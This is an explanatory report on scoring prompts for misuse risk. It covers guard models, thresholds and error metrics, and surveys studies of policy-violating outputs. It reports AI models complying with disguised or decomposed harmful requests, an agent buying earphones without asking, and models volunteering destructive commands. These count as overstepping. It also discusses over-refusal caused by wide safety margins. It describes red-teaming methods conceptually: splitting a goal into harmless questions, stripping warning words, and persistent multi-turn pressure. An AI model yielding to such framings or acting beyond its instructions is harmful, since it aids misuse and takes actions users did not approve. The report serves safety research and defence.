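# Scoring prompts for manipulation and policy violation, and detecting harmless-looking prompts that lead to harmful outputs

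## What does it mean to score a prompt, and why can a harmless-looking one be a problem?

Prompt scoring means giving a number to each message that people send to an AI model, so that the messages most likely to lead to a forbidden answer stand out. The companies that run these models, called operators, publish rules on how people may use them. OpenAI, which operates ChatGPT, prohibits uses such as harassment and weapons development (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). A policy violation is an output that an operator's written rules forbid. This makes scoring prompts difficult, because a check on an incoming message has to work before any output exists. Some messages reveal their purpose, but a reader who saw only the text of a harmless-looking prompt would not flag it, whatever the sender intends.

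Consider a man whose former partner has moved away and broken off contact. In one evening, he asks a chat assistant about the towns in a region, a pastime, and when people usually do it, then asks for help wording a friendly note. These are everyday requests, and the assistant answers all four. Together, though, the answers help him find a private person who wants to stay hidden. Suppose the operator's rules forbid that kind of help.

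### The path of a message

Large operators usually check his first question before it reaches the model, then check the model's answer, and may log a copy of the exchange. The checks are often guard models, separate models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a policy. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs such classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and they cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory as well as the typed message. Text that the user never wrote can therefore trigger a block. A block can come before the answer starts or halfway through it. In most cases a less capable Claude model then takes over the request, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

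OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a tiered system of checks. A fast classifier first decides only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where the company fears the most serious misuse. If it does, a slower model called a "safety reasoner" works out where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. For some higher-risk uses, the system also checks the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing text. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check is complete. None of these checks would apply to the man's question about a pastime, because it concerns neither area and so would never reach the reasoner.

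A single guard can check both the prompt and the response. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses the main model's internal state. It judges the prompt before the response begins, then computes a new risk score as the response grows, either at every token (a word or a piece of one) or every few tokens. The prompt and the response have separate thresholds. These two stages correspond to prompt-only scoring, which rates the user's text without seeing the model's response, and exchange scoring, which rates the prompt and response together.

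Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some misuse, such as state espionage or data extortion, shows up only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and the system records every access.

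Scoring a message is different from logging or blocking it. A log keeps messages without ranking them, so the man's four questions would be stored unmarked among everyone else's. A block stops one answer and need not leave a record. A score ranks messages by risk but doesn't keep or stop anything by itself. A block, a more expensive automated check or a person can then deal with the riskiest messages first. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context because, the company says, automated systems can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Staff may dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

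A score can also depend on who sent the prompt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company has assessed as higher risk, along with monitoring that uses more context. These accounts get more cautious answers than other accounts would get to the same questions.

A prompt's score can be kept or shared without its text. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. In August 2026 OpenAI went further and previewed a system in which its staff never see the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a business customer's related interactions, with OpenAI learning only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention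 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented this as a contrast with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The two approaches differ in who can read the prompts, but less in whether a record exists, because a system needs earlier messages to find a pattern over time. In OpenAI's design, those messages stay on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage that only the customer's keys can unlock.

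### Scores, thresholds and errors

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely a prompt, an exchange or a whole conversation is to involve a policy violation. The threshold is the score at or above which the system acts. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language models, uses a classifier that divides a total probability of 1 among several labels, including "unsafe". The guard refuses a prompt if "unsafe" receives 0.43 or more. Otherwise, it calculates the classifier's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the largest probability on any label, and sends the prompt to review if the uncertainty is 0.45 or more. It lets all other prompts through. For example, a prompt with 0.40 on "unsafe" and less on every other label has an uncertainty of 0.60, so it goes to review. The guard also has a stricter setting that lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, and under that setting it refuses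 the same prompt with the same score.

We judge a score by how well it sorts prompts whose true labels we already know. Suppose a detector has scored 100 prompts, of which 10 would lead to a policy violation ("harmful") and 90 would not.

| Risk score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 6 | 3 |
| From 0.4 to just under 0.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Below 0.4 | 2 | 81 |
| All | 10 | 90 |

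With the threshold at 0.4, the detector flags 17 prompts. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, is 8 out of 17, or 47%. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. More than half of the flagged prompts are harmless, even though the detector flags only one in ten harmless prompts.

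Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false-positive rate to about 3% and raises precision to 67%, but lowers recall to 60%. Google notes in its machine-learning course that improving precision or recall often worsens the other, and advises prioritizing recall when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when harmful cases are rare. At the 0.4 threshold, the detector gets 89 of the 100 prompts right, while one that flagged nothing would get 90. Teaching slides from Stanford give a similar example, a data set on which always answering "false" is correct 61% of the time.

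Another measure, AUC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The table allows 900 such pairs (10 times 90). The pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, plus half of the pairs in the same row, total 780, so the AUC is 780/900, or about 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how many people a given threshold will block.

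The figure of ten harmful prompts in a hundred was also chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful, does not affect recall or the false-positive rate, but it strongly affects precision. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, about one in thirteen of the same detector's flags at the 0.4 threshold would be correct.

Operators sometimes choose to accept more errors of one kind in order to make fewer of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Lowering the threshold in the table from 0.7 to 0.4 is the same kind of change, and it catches two more harmful prompts but also stops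 six more harmless ones. The drawback of a wider margin is over-refusal, which means declining or blocking legitimate requests.

Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a detector that ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to build one. The company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, added detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier on new data.

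All of these measures rely on labelling each prompt separately, which doesn't work for the man's four questions. A careful labeller would correctly mark each one harmless, so a detector with an AUC of 1 on such labels would let all four through.

### Five routes to a harmful output

A harmless-looking prompt can lead to harm simply because the model makes a mistake. In *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) separate this case from misuse by classifying interactions by whether the user means harm and whether the response is harmful. An attacker who gets a harmful response has broken through the safeguards, whereas a harmful response to a well-meaning user is what they call a secondary risk. They describe two patterns of secondary risk. In an excessive response, the model completes the task and then adds something harmful. In speculative advice,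 it drifts away from the request and recommends something unsafe that nobody asked for. In their example, a person wants to tidy up a disk and receives commands that could destroy data.

Not every such failure is a policy violation. Bad advice about a disk may break no written rule, but an answer that volunteers a link between race and crime, another example from Chen and colleagues, very likely does. They found both patterns across 16 models, using a search program built to find prompts that trigger them. This shows that the failure is widespread across models, but not how often it occurs in everyday use. Because the user isn't malicious and the prompt contains no warning signs, prompt-only scoring could at best learn which subjects a particular model tends to get wrong. Exchange scoring can also examine the faulty answer.

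A prompt can also pair a harmless task with harmful material, as when someone asks for a translation or summary of a document that promotes violence. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train models mainly to judge the task, and that a model may never judge the content. A professional translator has a code of ethics for this situation and should decline. The researchers tested nine models on nine everyday tasks using 1,357 pieces of harmful text, and many of the models did the tasks anyway.

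A person who asks for a translation already has the text, which is some reason for less concern if they only read it privately. It is a much weaker reason when the output opens the text to a new audience or when the task invites the model to extend the material from its own knowledge, as some of the nine tasks did. The sender may be malicious, or may be a researcher or someone who never read the attachment, but in each case the input contains the full text. The prompt looks harmless only to a reader who stops at the instruction. A check that also covers the files could detect the harmful material, but it may still miss it. Chu and colleagues found that the external safeguards they tested were not robust on such inputs.

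A dual-use prompt has no hidden content, but the same words have good and bad uses, and the text does not show which one the sender has in mind. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could send identical questions, and any scoring method that sees only the text must give both the same score. A detector can still identify the subject and flag all of it, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, but most of the people it stops may well be honest. More text analysis will not solve this, because the text does not show who is asking. Both companies have therefore set up programmes that give vetted professionals wider access.

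A sender disguises a prompt by giving a false answer to that question. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors exploit the ambiguity of biology to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The sender of a disguised prompt always means to mislead, though the motive can be anything from an attack to curiosity about the safeguards. Some senders use a manipulation tactic, which is a way of wording or framing a request to make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. A familiar tactic can be recognised in the prompt. Other senders tell a plausible cover story in plain language, and their prompts may contain nothing that an honest researcher would not also have written.

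Manipulation and harm therefore need separate scores. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) classifies its test prompts by how harmful they are (benign, borderline or harmful) and by how adversarial their wording is. Every combination occurs, including innocent questions worded like attacks and terrible requests made directly. Several commercial detectors in the study had learned to recognise known attack patterns but flagged almost none of the undisguised harmful questions. Those products are from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but it is easy to build a detector that confuses manipulation with harm. A high manipulation score means that the sender is trying to get round a safeguard, and the request itself may or may not be dangerous.

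The man with four questions instead spreads his goal across them, a method called decomposition. He tells no lies and attaches nothing, and the model answers correctly each time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines the method as splitting a harmful intent into a sequence of requests that can accomplish it together, though none can alone. *Magnet* (2026) describes a user who collects capabilities piece by piece until their union equals the target, possibly from separate sessions with no shared memory. OpenAI includes individually permissible steps that a user combines across sessions, accounts, products and tools among the threats its safeguards have to meet.

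Decomposition means deliberately splitting a request, and by definition no single prompt contains enough evidence to detect it. It also fits poorly with the idea of a policy violation, because each of the four answers complies with the rules on its own and the violation lies in the set as a whole. Only a system that looks at the messages together can find the evidence, which is why decomposition, more than any other route, drives the argument over logs. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluate every interaction on its own. Such a system would evaluate the man's four prompts without connecting them.

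Risk can also rise within a single conversation, whether or not the person planned it. This is called escalation. The person may grow angrier or more desperate from one turn to the next, and their requests may become riskier. OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence use conversations in which typically no single message reveals the intent, though the wider context can make it clear.

Reading the messages together does not establish whether the sender means harm either. A woman about to move to the region who hopes to take up the pastime and make friends there could send the same four questions in the same order. A system that scored the set high enough to stop the man would also stop her, unless it had information beyond the questions.

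## How often do harmless-looking prompts produce policy-violating outputs?

The rate of policy-violating outputs depends mostly on which prompts are tested. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave an image model 10,000 prompts, and a classifier flagged 20.6% of the resulting pictures as unsafe. The rate was 0.9% for the 1,000 safe prompts and 22.8% for the 9,000 adversarial prompts, which aim to draw out unsafe pictures. With 9,000 safe prompts and 1,000 adversarial ones, the overall rate would have been about 3.1%.

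A violation rate is the share of a stated set of prompts that produces a policy violation. Most published rates don't measure exactly this, because researchers rarely apply an operator's written rules. They use another model or a classifier, called a judge, to label each output as safe or unsafe by its own standard. The rate can depend heavily on the judge. When Friedrich's team ran four classifiers on the same images from one version of their model, the rates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, a gap about as large as the effect the team wanted to measure.

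### Ordinary requests

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate for ordinary text prompts. They tested for secondary risks with 650 harmless requests in eight areas, including privacy, financial harm and system instability. A language model drafted the requests, and people helped filter them. They tested nine text models from early 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. Another language model judged the answers, and the published rates are averages over five runs.

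The team measured both patterns of secondary risk on randomly drawn prompts. Depending on the model, 13% to 25% of prompts led to an excessive response and 10% to 24% led to speculative advice. Claude 3.7 had the lowest rates and Gemma 2 the highest. When the team added a picture to each request and tested models that accept images, the rates were slightly lower, at 8% to 21%.

Those numbers are high for requests that nobody would flag, probably in part because of how the team built the set. They paired each request with a specific harmful behaviour it might trigger, whereas many everyday prompts have no obvious way to go wrong. The category of excessive responses is also broader than policy violations, since it includes responses that are merely long or misleading. The share of everyday prompts that lead to a policy violation should therefore be well below 10%, though the study doesn't show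 how far below.

The same study includes much higher figures, 58% to 76% for excessive responses and 51% to 68% for speculative advice. These come from a program that searched for bad cases, using about 30 queries per prompt and favouring the versions that produced the most harm. They measure how easy it is to find a harmless-looking prompt that goes wrong, which is useful to know before a launch, but not how often users encounter one by chance.

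Prompts that the search program found on GPT-4o also triggered harmful outputs on five other models 40% to 46% of the time, and those found on Claude 3.7 did so 36% to 43% of the time. Both ranges are roughly twice the rate for random prompts on those five models. Some of the risk seems to lie in the prompt, whichever model answers it, so a detector used for everyday scoring might learn to recognise part of that risk without seeing the answer.

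The team also ran four models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, phone or website instead of only replying. Prompts from the search led to harm in 35% to 58% of cases, depending on the model and the task. One user told an agent to find a pair of earphones, and it ordered them without asking. The wording of that request contains nothing to detect, and a check on the wording of the reply could also miss the problem because the harm was in the purchase.

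Requests from real users would make a better sample than requests written for a test. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 14,727 English prompts about digital security and privacy from WildChat, a widely used collection of 3.2 million conversations between people and chatbots. They selected 270 prompts that ask for advice, and five models answered each one ten times. Three models then scored every answer from 1 to 10 against a checklist of what a correct answer should cover. GPT 5.5 gave "good enough" answers to 98% of the prompts, and Llama 4 to 47%.

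The checklists measure quality, so the other 2% and 53% are not violation rates. A vague answer about passwords can score poorly without breaking any rule. On this subject, a violation could even score well, since someone planning a break-in also wants a complete and correct answer.

The study is more useful as evidence about measurement. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average marks, so the team averaged the scores of all three judges. A study with only one model as judge can't make this correction. Kim and colleagues also found that the commercial models sometimes contradicted themselves when they answered the same question again, even on questions they usually answered well. If answers can change in content between runs, a prompt that produces no violation in one run may produce one in another, and a test that runs each prompt once will miss some of these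 cases.

In a separate sample of 450 security prompts, Kim and colleagues found that 6.9% sought help with attacks or exploits. The team took 50 prompts from each of nine topics, regardless of how common the topic was, and had already removed conversations flagged as toxic and prompts that began with familiar phrases for bypassing safeguards. The 6.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often users mean harm. It also doesn't show how often policy violations occur, because those depend on the model's answers and the team classified only the prompts.

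The team also read 100 conversations by hand to see how much context is lost when a prompt is read alone. Only 10 of the 171 security prompts in them depended on earlier messages. At least in security, a single prompt is usually enough to understand the question, though it may not reveal the user's purpose.

### Harmless tasks with harmful text

Rates are often higher when the user supplies harmful material. Chu and colleagues paired each of their nine everyday tasks with each of their harmful texts, which gave 12,213 outputs per model. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that sorts text into categories of harm, flagged 35.5% of the outputs from GPT-5.2 and 38.9% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. Across all nine models, the rate ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-5.2, had a rate of 21.7%.

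The rate of flagged outputs depended heavily on the task. Averaged over the nine models, translation led to a flagged output for 51% of the texts, summarising for 40%, and a request for new posts on the same topic for only 7%. The subject also mattered. On average, a text with graphic violence led to flagged outputs on nearly five of the nine tasks, and a hateful text on fewer than one.

A model without safety training wrote the texts used to measure these rates, and the team kept only those that the Moderation API flagged. The same API then judged the outputs. It will often flag a faithful translation of a text it has already flagged, so the translation rate mostly measures how often the model translated the text instead of declining. The team also rated how closely the harmful outputs followed the user's text, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for translating, polishing and summarising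 was above 4.9, which means that nearly all of the harm in those outputs came from the prompt.

The judge makes errors too. The team compared several classifiers with human labels on 600 outputs. The Moderation API did about as well as two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, which were right about 80% of the time. At that error rate, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

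Every input in this test contained harmful text. Converting the 35.5% figure into a rate for everyday translation and summary requests would require knowing how many users supply such text, which the study did not measure. The models produced far fewer harmful outputs when the prompt explicitly told them to check the material first. This suggests that many failures happen because the model never assesses the text, rather than because it misjudges it.

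### Image models

The comparison between ordinary and adversarial prompts is cleaner for image models, because two teams tested both kinds on the same model. The older study, *ART* (2024), tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, without the safety filters that products often add. The ordinary prompts were 255 captions from a standard collection of everyday photographs. The model generated five pictures per caption, and six detectors checked them. Sixteen captions (6.27%) led to at least one flagged picture. The study also used a program to write prompts designed to find failures. Of these, 56.25% both passed four automatic checks on their wording and led to at least one flagged picture.

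The 6.27% failure rate overstates how often pictures were flagged, because a caption failed if any of the six detectors flagged any of its five pictures. Each caption therefore had 30 chances to fail. Seven captions did not pass the wording checks, which left 248 captions and 1,240 pictures. The detectors raised 24 flags, and since two detectors can flag the same picture, they flagged between 1.3% and 1.9% of the pictures. The researchers attribute most of these flags to the detectors' sensitivity.

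Friedrich and colleagues got a similar figure two years later with a different model. To test whether unsafe pictures in the training data cause unsafe outputs, they trained the same model seven times on data sets of different sizes, with zero to 9.6% unsafe pictures. For the 1,000 safe prompts, LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, flagged between 5 and 15 pictures per model, or 0.5% to 1.5%. The lowest and highest counts both came from models with 9.6% unsafe training data, which is consistent with the differences being due to chance. The team regards a rate of about 1% as classifier noise.

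On the 9,000 adversarial prompts, however, the rate rose from 18.3% for the model with no unsafe training pictures to 29.2% for one whose training pictures were 9.6% unsafe. The contamination had an effect only under adversarial prompts, so an operator who tested these seven models with everyday prompts could not have told the cleanest from the most contaminated. A low rate on ordinary prompts is therefore poor evidence that the rate will stay low when someone tries to misuse the model.

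Even the model trained without unsafe pictures often produced them when given adversarial prompts. The team suspects that it can combine individually safe elements into an unsafe picture, in which case cleaner data would solve only part of the problem. They also ran their prompts on 17 open image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of flagged pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. More capable models can draw unsafe scenes more convincingly, so the share could have risen even if safeguards had not weakened.

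None of these adversarial rates measures how often disguised requests produce violating outputs, because an adversarial prompt may look openly harmful. A substantial portion of the prompts came from sites where people share their work with image models, so not all of them were written for research. But Friedrich and colleagues point out that the set does not reflect typical use, since nine in ten of its prompts are adversarial.

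### Disguised requests

In *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) assembled 400 harmful prompts disguised as technical design tasks and 100 benign prompts for comparison. They gave the prompts to three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B), and GPT-4o graded each answer on a four-step scale from full rejection to full obedience. By those grades, the models fully obeyed 94.25% of the harmful prompts and fully rejected the other 5.75%. They obeyed all of the benign prompts.

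The 94.25% figure looks suspicious because all three models had exactly the same rates and no answer received either of the two middle grades. Three models from different companies are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the grades may reflect the prompts more than the answers. GPT-4o also misgraded a harmless short story elsewhere in the study, giving it low marks for safety.

Other scores from the same judge, GPT-4o, suggest a milder reading. It rated the answers from 0 to 20 on several scales, with higher scores for safer answers. Answers to the disguised prompts averaged about 12 for awareness of danger and about 9 for harmful potential, compared with about 19 and 20 for answers to the benign prompts. The models seemed to notice some of the danger, even if they still did most of what the prompts asked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because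 the harmful prompts were highly technical and the benign ones were simpler.

It is also unclear how many of these answers would violate a policy. Some of the published prompts could have come from a lawful engineering firm, and the danger lies in how someone might use the design. An operator's rules might forbid some of the designs and permit others, so an answer that complies with a prompt isn't necessarily a violation. This dual-use problem affects the judge as much as the model. The three models are also much smaller than those used by the large chat services, and Zheng and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger models.

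Larger models have a related weakness. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, tested ten models on two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. In their original wording, an average of 3.86% of the AdvBench requests and 10.55% of the HarmBench requests succeeded. After the researchers removed overt warning words, the averages rose to 87.54% for AdvBench and 79.10% for HarmBench. A request counted as successful if a language model judged the answer to be both unsafe and practical.

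A violation rate of 3.86% on the original AdvBench is good evidence that models refuse requests that sound criminal, but very weak evidence about requests that don't. Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another request in the set. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse several, so the set provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

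The higher rates also have limits. They apply to test-set requests that were openly harmful before they were disguised, and they do not show how many real users disguise their requests. Still, both studies suggest that models often comply with disguised requests they would refuse if stated openly, and that the violation rate for disguised requests can be many times the rate for open requests with the same goals.

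### Long conversations

The studies so far mostly test one prompt at a time. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured what happens when a user persists after a refusal. They tested two openly harmful opening requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional and one about building weapons, on three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the goal, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

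At the first reply, 85% to 100% of responses were safe, depending on the model and the request. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by turn 11, and to between 15% and 44% by turn 101. Turns count both speakers, so the model has replied six times by turn 11 and 51 times by turn 101. Safety began to fall around turn 3 or 4, steeply at first and then more slowly.

Llama Guard judged 15% of Gemma 4's replies at turn 101 safe and 85% unsafe, across 2,500 conversations that began with the medical request. The share of conversations that stayed safe throughout is at most 15% and may be much lower, because a conversation with a safe reply at turn 101 can have had an unsafe one earlier.

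The 85% is also not a violation rate for harmless-looking prompts, because each conversation opened with a request that a reader would flag. Harmless-looking prompts did appear later, however. Llama Guard also labelled the simulated user's messages, and it generally judged more of them safe as the conversation went on. After turn 30 or 40, the share of safe messages was near or above half much of the time, while the model's replies kept getting worse. A check on the latest message alone would pass many of the prompts that led to unsafe replies at this stage.

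Salmani and Lewis offer two tentative explanations for this. A late message can look harmless because the dangerous part of the request came earlier in the conversation. The model's earlier concessions may also make further ones more likely. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations from the effects of repetition or conversation length, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

Two opening requests are too few to estimate a general rate. Some of the "unsafe" replies to the medical request might also break no rule, because an operator may permit more health information than Llama Guard does. The weapons request largely avoids that problem. All three models gave only safe first replies to it, but by turn 101 the share of safe replies was between 36% and 44%, so strict labels on medical advice cannot be the only cause of the decline.

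### What operators publish

Operators test their own models and publish the results in system cards. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured how often the model avoided forbidden output in conversations representing difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built this test because models were scoring near the maximum on its older tests, and it chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

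In the GPT-6 Astra system card, published on September 3, 2026, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from human testers. The improvement extends to high-severity cases in which the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Those cases are close to harmless-looking prompts, and the result suggests that training can make responses to them safer.

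Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. It also found that Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with little over-refusal. Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 improve on claude.ai, where its safety instructions accompany the conversation. A model's violation rate can therefore depend on the product around it, and a test of the bare model may overstate how often users of the app encounter violations.

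Comparisons like these show whether a new model does better or worse than an old one on the same hard cases. They do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, and a company can raise or lower its own violation rate by choosing harder or easier cases.

None of the test results above measures the share of live traffic that ends in a policy violation. An operator could estimate that share by judging a random sample of real exchanges under its own rules, but the judge's false positives could outnumber the real violations. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is a violation. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges would flag about 100 others. The operator would measure a violation rate of about 1%, almost entirely because of false positives. The 1% that Friedrich and colleagues measured on safe prompts may also consist mostly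 of false positives. A reliable estimate would require people to review the flagged exchanges, and a much larger sample.

The total number of violations also depends on how common each kind of prompt is. In an invented example, one prompt in 1,000 is a disguised request, the model complies with 90% of those requests, and 0.1% of all other prompts lead to a violation. A million prompts would then produce 900 violations from disguised requests and 999 from the rest. A low violation rate across many ordinary prompts can therefore add as much to the total as a high rate across a few disguised ones. The violations would probably differ in severity, but a violation rate counts an answer that repeats a slur the same as one that helps to build a weapon.

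All of the rates below exclude violations that arise only when several harmless answers are combined. The judges in these studies label one output at a time, so they would pass each of the four answers given to the man who used everyday questions to find his former partner. His case would not appear in either group.

| Prompts | Source | Models | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, drawn at random | Chen and colleagues | Nine text models | Language model | 10–25% led to a harmful pattern |
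| Harmless requests, found by search | Chen and colleagues | Nine text models | Language model | 51–76% led to a harmful pattern |
| Real security and privacy questions | Kim and colleagues | Five text models | Three language models with checklists | Answer quality only: "good enough" for 98% (GPT 5.5) and 47% (Llama 4) |
| Everyday tasks on harmful text | Chu and colleagues | Nine text models | OpenAI's Moderation API | 4–45% of outputs flagged |
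| Captions of everyday photographs | *ART* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Six detectors | 6% led to a flagged picture in five tries |
| Image prompts written to find failures | *ART* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Six detectors | 56% passed wording checks and led to a flagged picture in five tries |
| Safe image prompts | Friedrich and colleagues | Seven versions of one image model | LlavaGuard | 0.5–1.5% of pictures flagged |
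| Adversarial image prompts | Friedrich and colleagues | Seven versions of one image model | LlavaGuard | 18–29% of pictures flagged |
| Disguised technical design tasks | Zheng and colleagues | Three small text models | GPT-4o | 94% fully obeyed |
| Standard harmful requests without warning words | Golchin and Wetter | Ten text models | Language model | 79% and 88% succeeded, on two test sets |
| Openly harmful requests, pursued for 101 turns | Salmani and Lewis | Three open text models | Llama Guard 4 | 56–85% of replies at the last turn unsafe |

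## How is a single prompt scored?

Scoring methods differ in the information they use and the amount of computing they need. Every method has to score prompts that look harmless but could serve a harmful purpose, such as a question about how to scan a network for open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Administrators scan their own networks to find ports they should close, and intruders scan other people's networks to find a way in.

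### Word patterns and embeddings

The method that needs the least computation is a list of words and phrases, each with a weight. A program calculates the score by adding up the weights of the entries it finds in the prompt. If "scan" has a weight of 1 and "open ports" a weight of 2, the question scores 3. This takes almost no computation, and the operator can always see where a score came from. But the score doesn't take into account what the prompt means. A programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process gets points for "kill", while a harmful request in neutral words gets none. Golchin and Wetter's experiment showed that even large models depend heavily on overt warning words, and a word list depends on them entirely.

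Embeddings depend less on exact vocabulary. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, x, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small classifier multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get z = w·x + b. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. The classifier learns its weights from examples labelled by people or models.

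Such a classifier can recognise a paraphrase that no word list contains. But an embedding mostly captures a text's topic, so an administrator's question about port scanning and an intruder's get similar embeddings and similar scores. One sensible use of the classifier is to select text for a better judge to review. OpenAI does this with a method called LASER, which combines logistic classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find data worth including in safety evaluations.

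### Guard models

A guard model is a language model, and its score comes from the way language models choose words. At each step, the model computes a raw value z for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is e^z for that token divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. The operator gives the guard a policy and a prompt and asks for a verdict that begins with "safe" or "unsafe". In the simplest case each word is a single token, and the risk score is the share of "unsafe" in the probability of the two words:

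s = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the score equals σ(z_unsafe − z_safe) and depends only on the difference between the two raw values.

If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "safe" 0.63 for the port question, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.63), or 0.30. The gap between the raw values is ln(0.27/0.63), about −0.85, and σ(−0.85) gives the same score. A guard that printed only the likelier word would output "safe" both for this question and for a cake recipe with a score of 0.001, so the operator couldn't tell that the port question was much closer to the threshold for "unsafe".

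The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes guards with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Qwen, the model-building team at Alibaba, trained them on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. Some were pairs with similar wording, such as a question about making a weapon and one about making a cake, so that the guards would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

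Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or the application's policy. To find them, Qwen trained a stricter and a more lenient version of the guard and marked the texts on which the two disagreed. These texts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

Strict mode scores better on some test sets and loose mode on others, evidently because the labellers had different standards for what counts as harmful. Qwen reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. The largest guard scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, a set of user queries to an open-source chatbot. On Aegis, another test set, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

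Qwen's average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets is calculated using the better mode for each set. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 for PolyGuard, another guard in the same comparison. Choosing the better mode is defensible because an operator with a settled policy would do the same, but the operator needs its own labelled examples to know which mode is better.

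### Calibration

A guard model's score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm, so that 80% of the prompts scored 0.8 turn out to be harmful. A guard can rank prompts well and still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models at the time were miscalibrated and tested corrections that don't require retraining.

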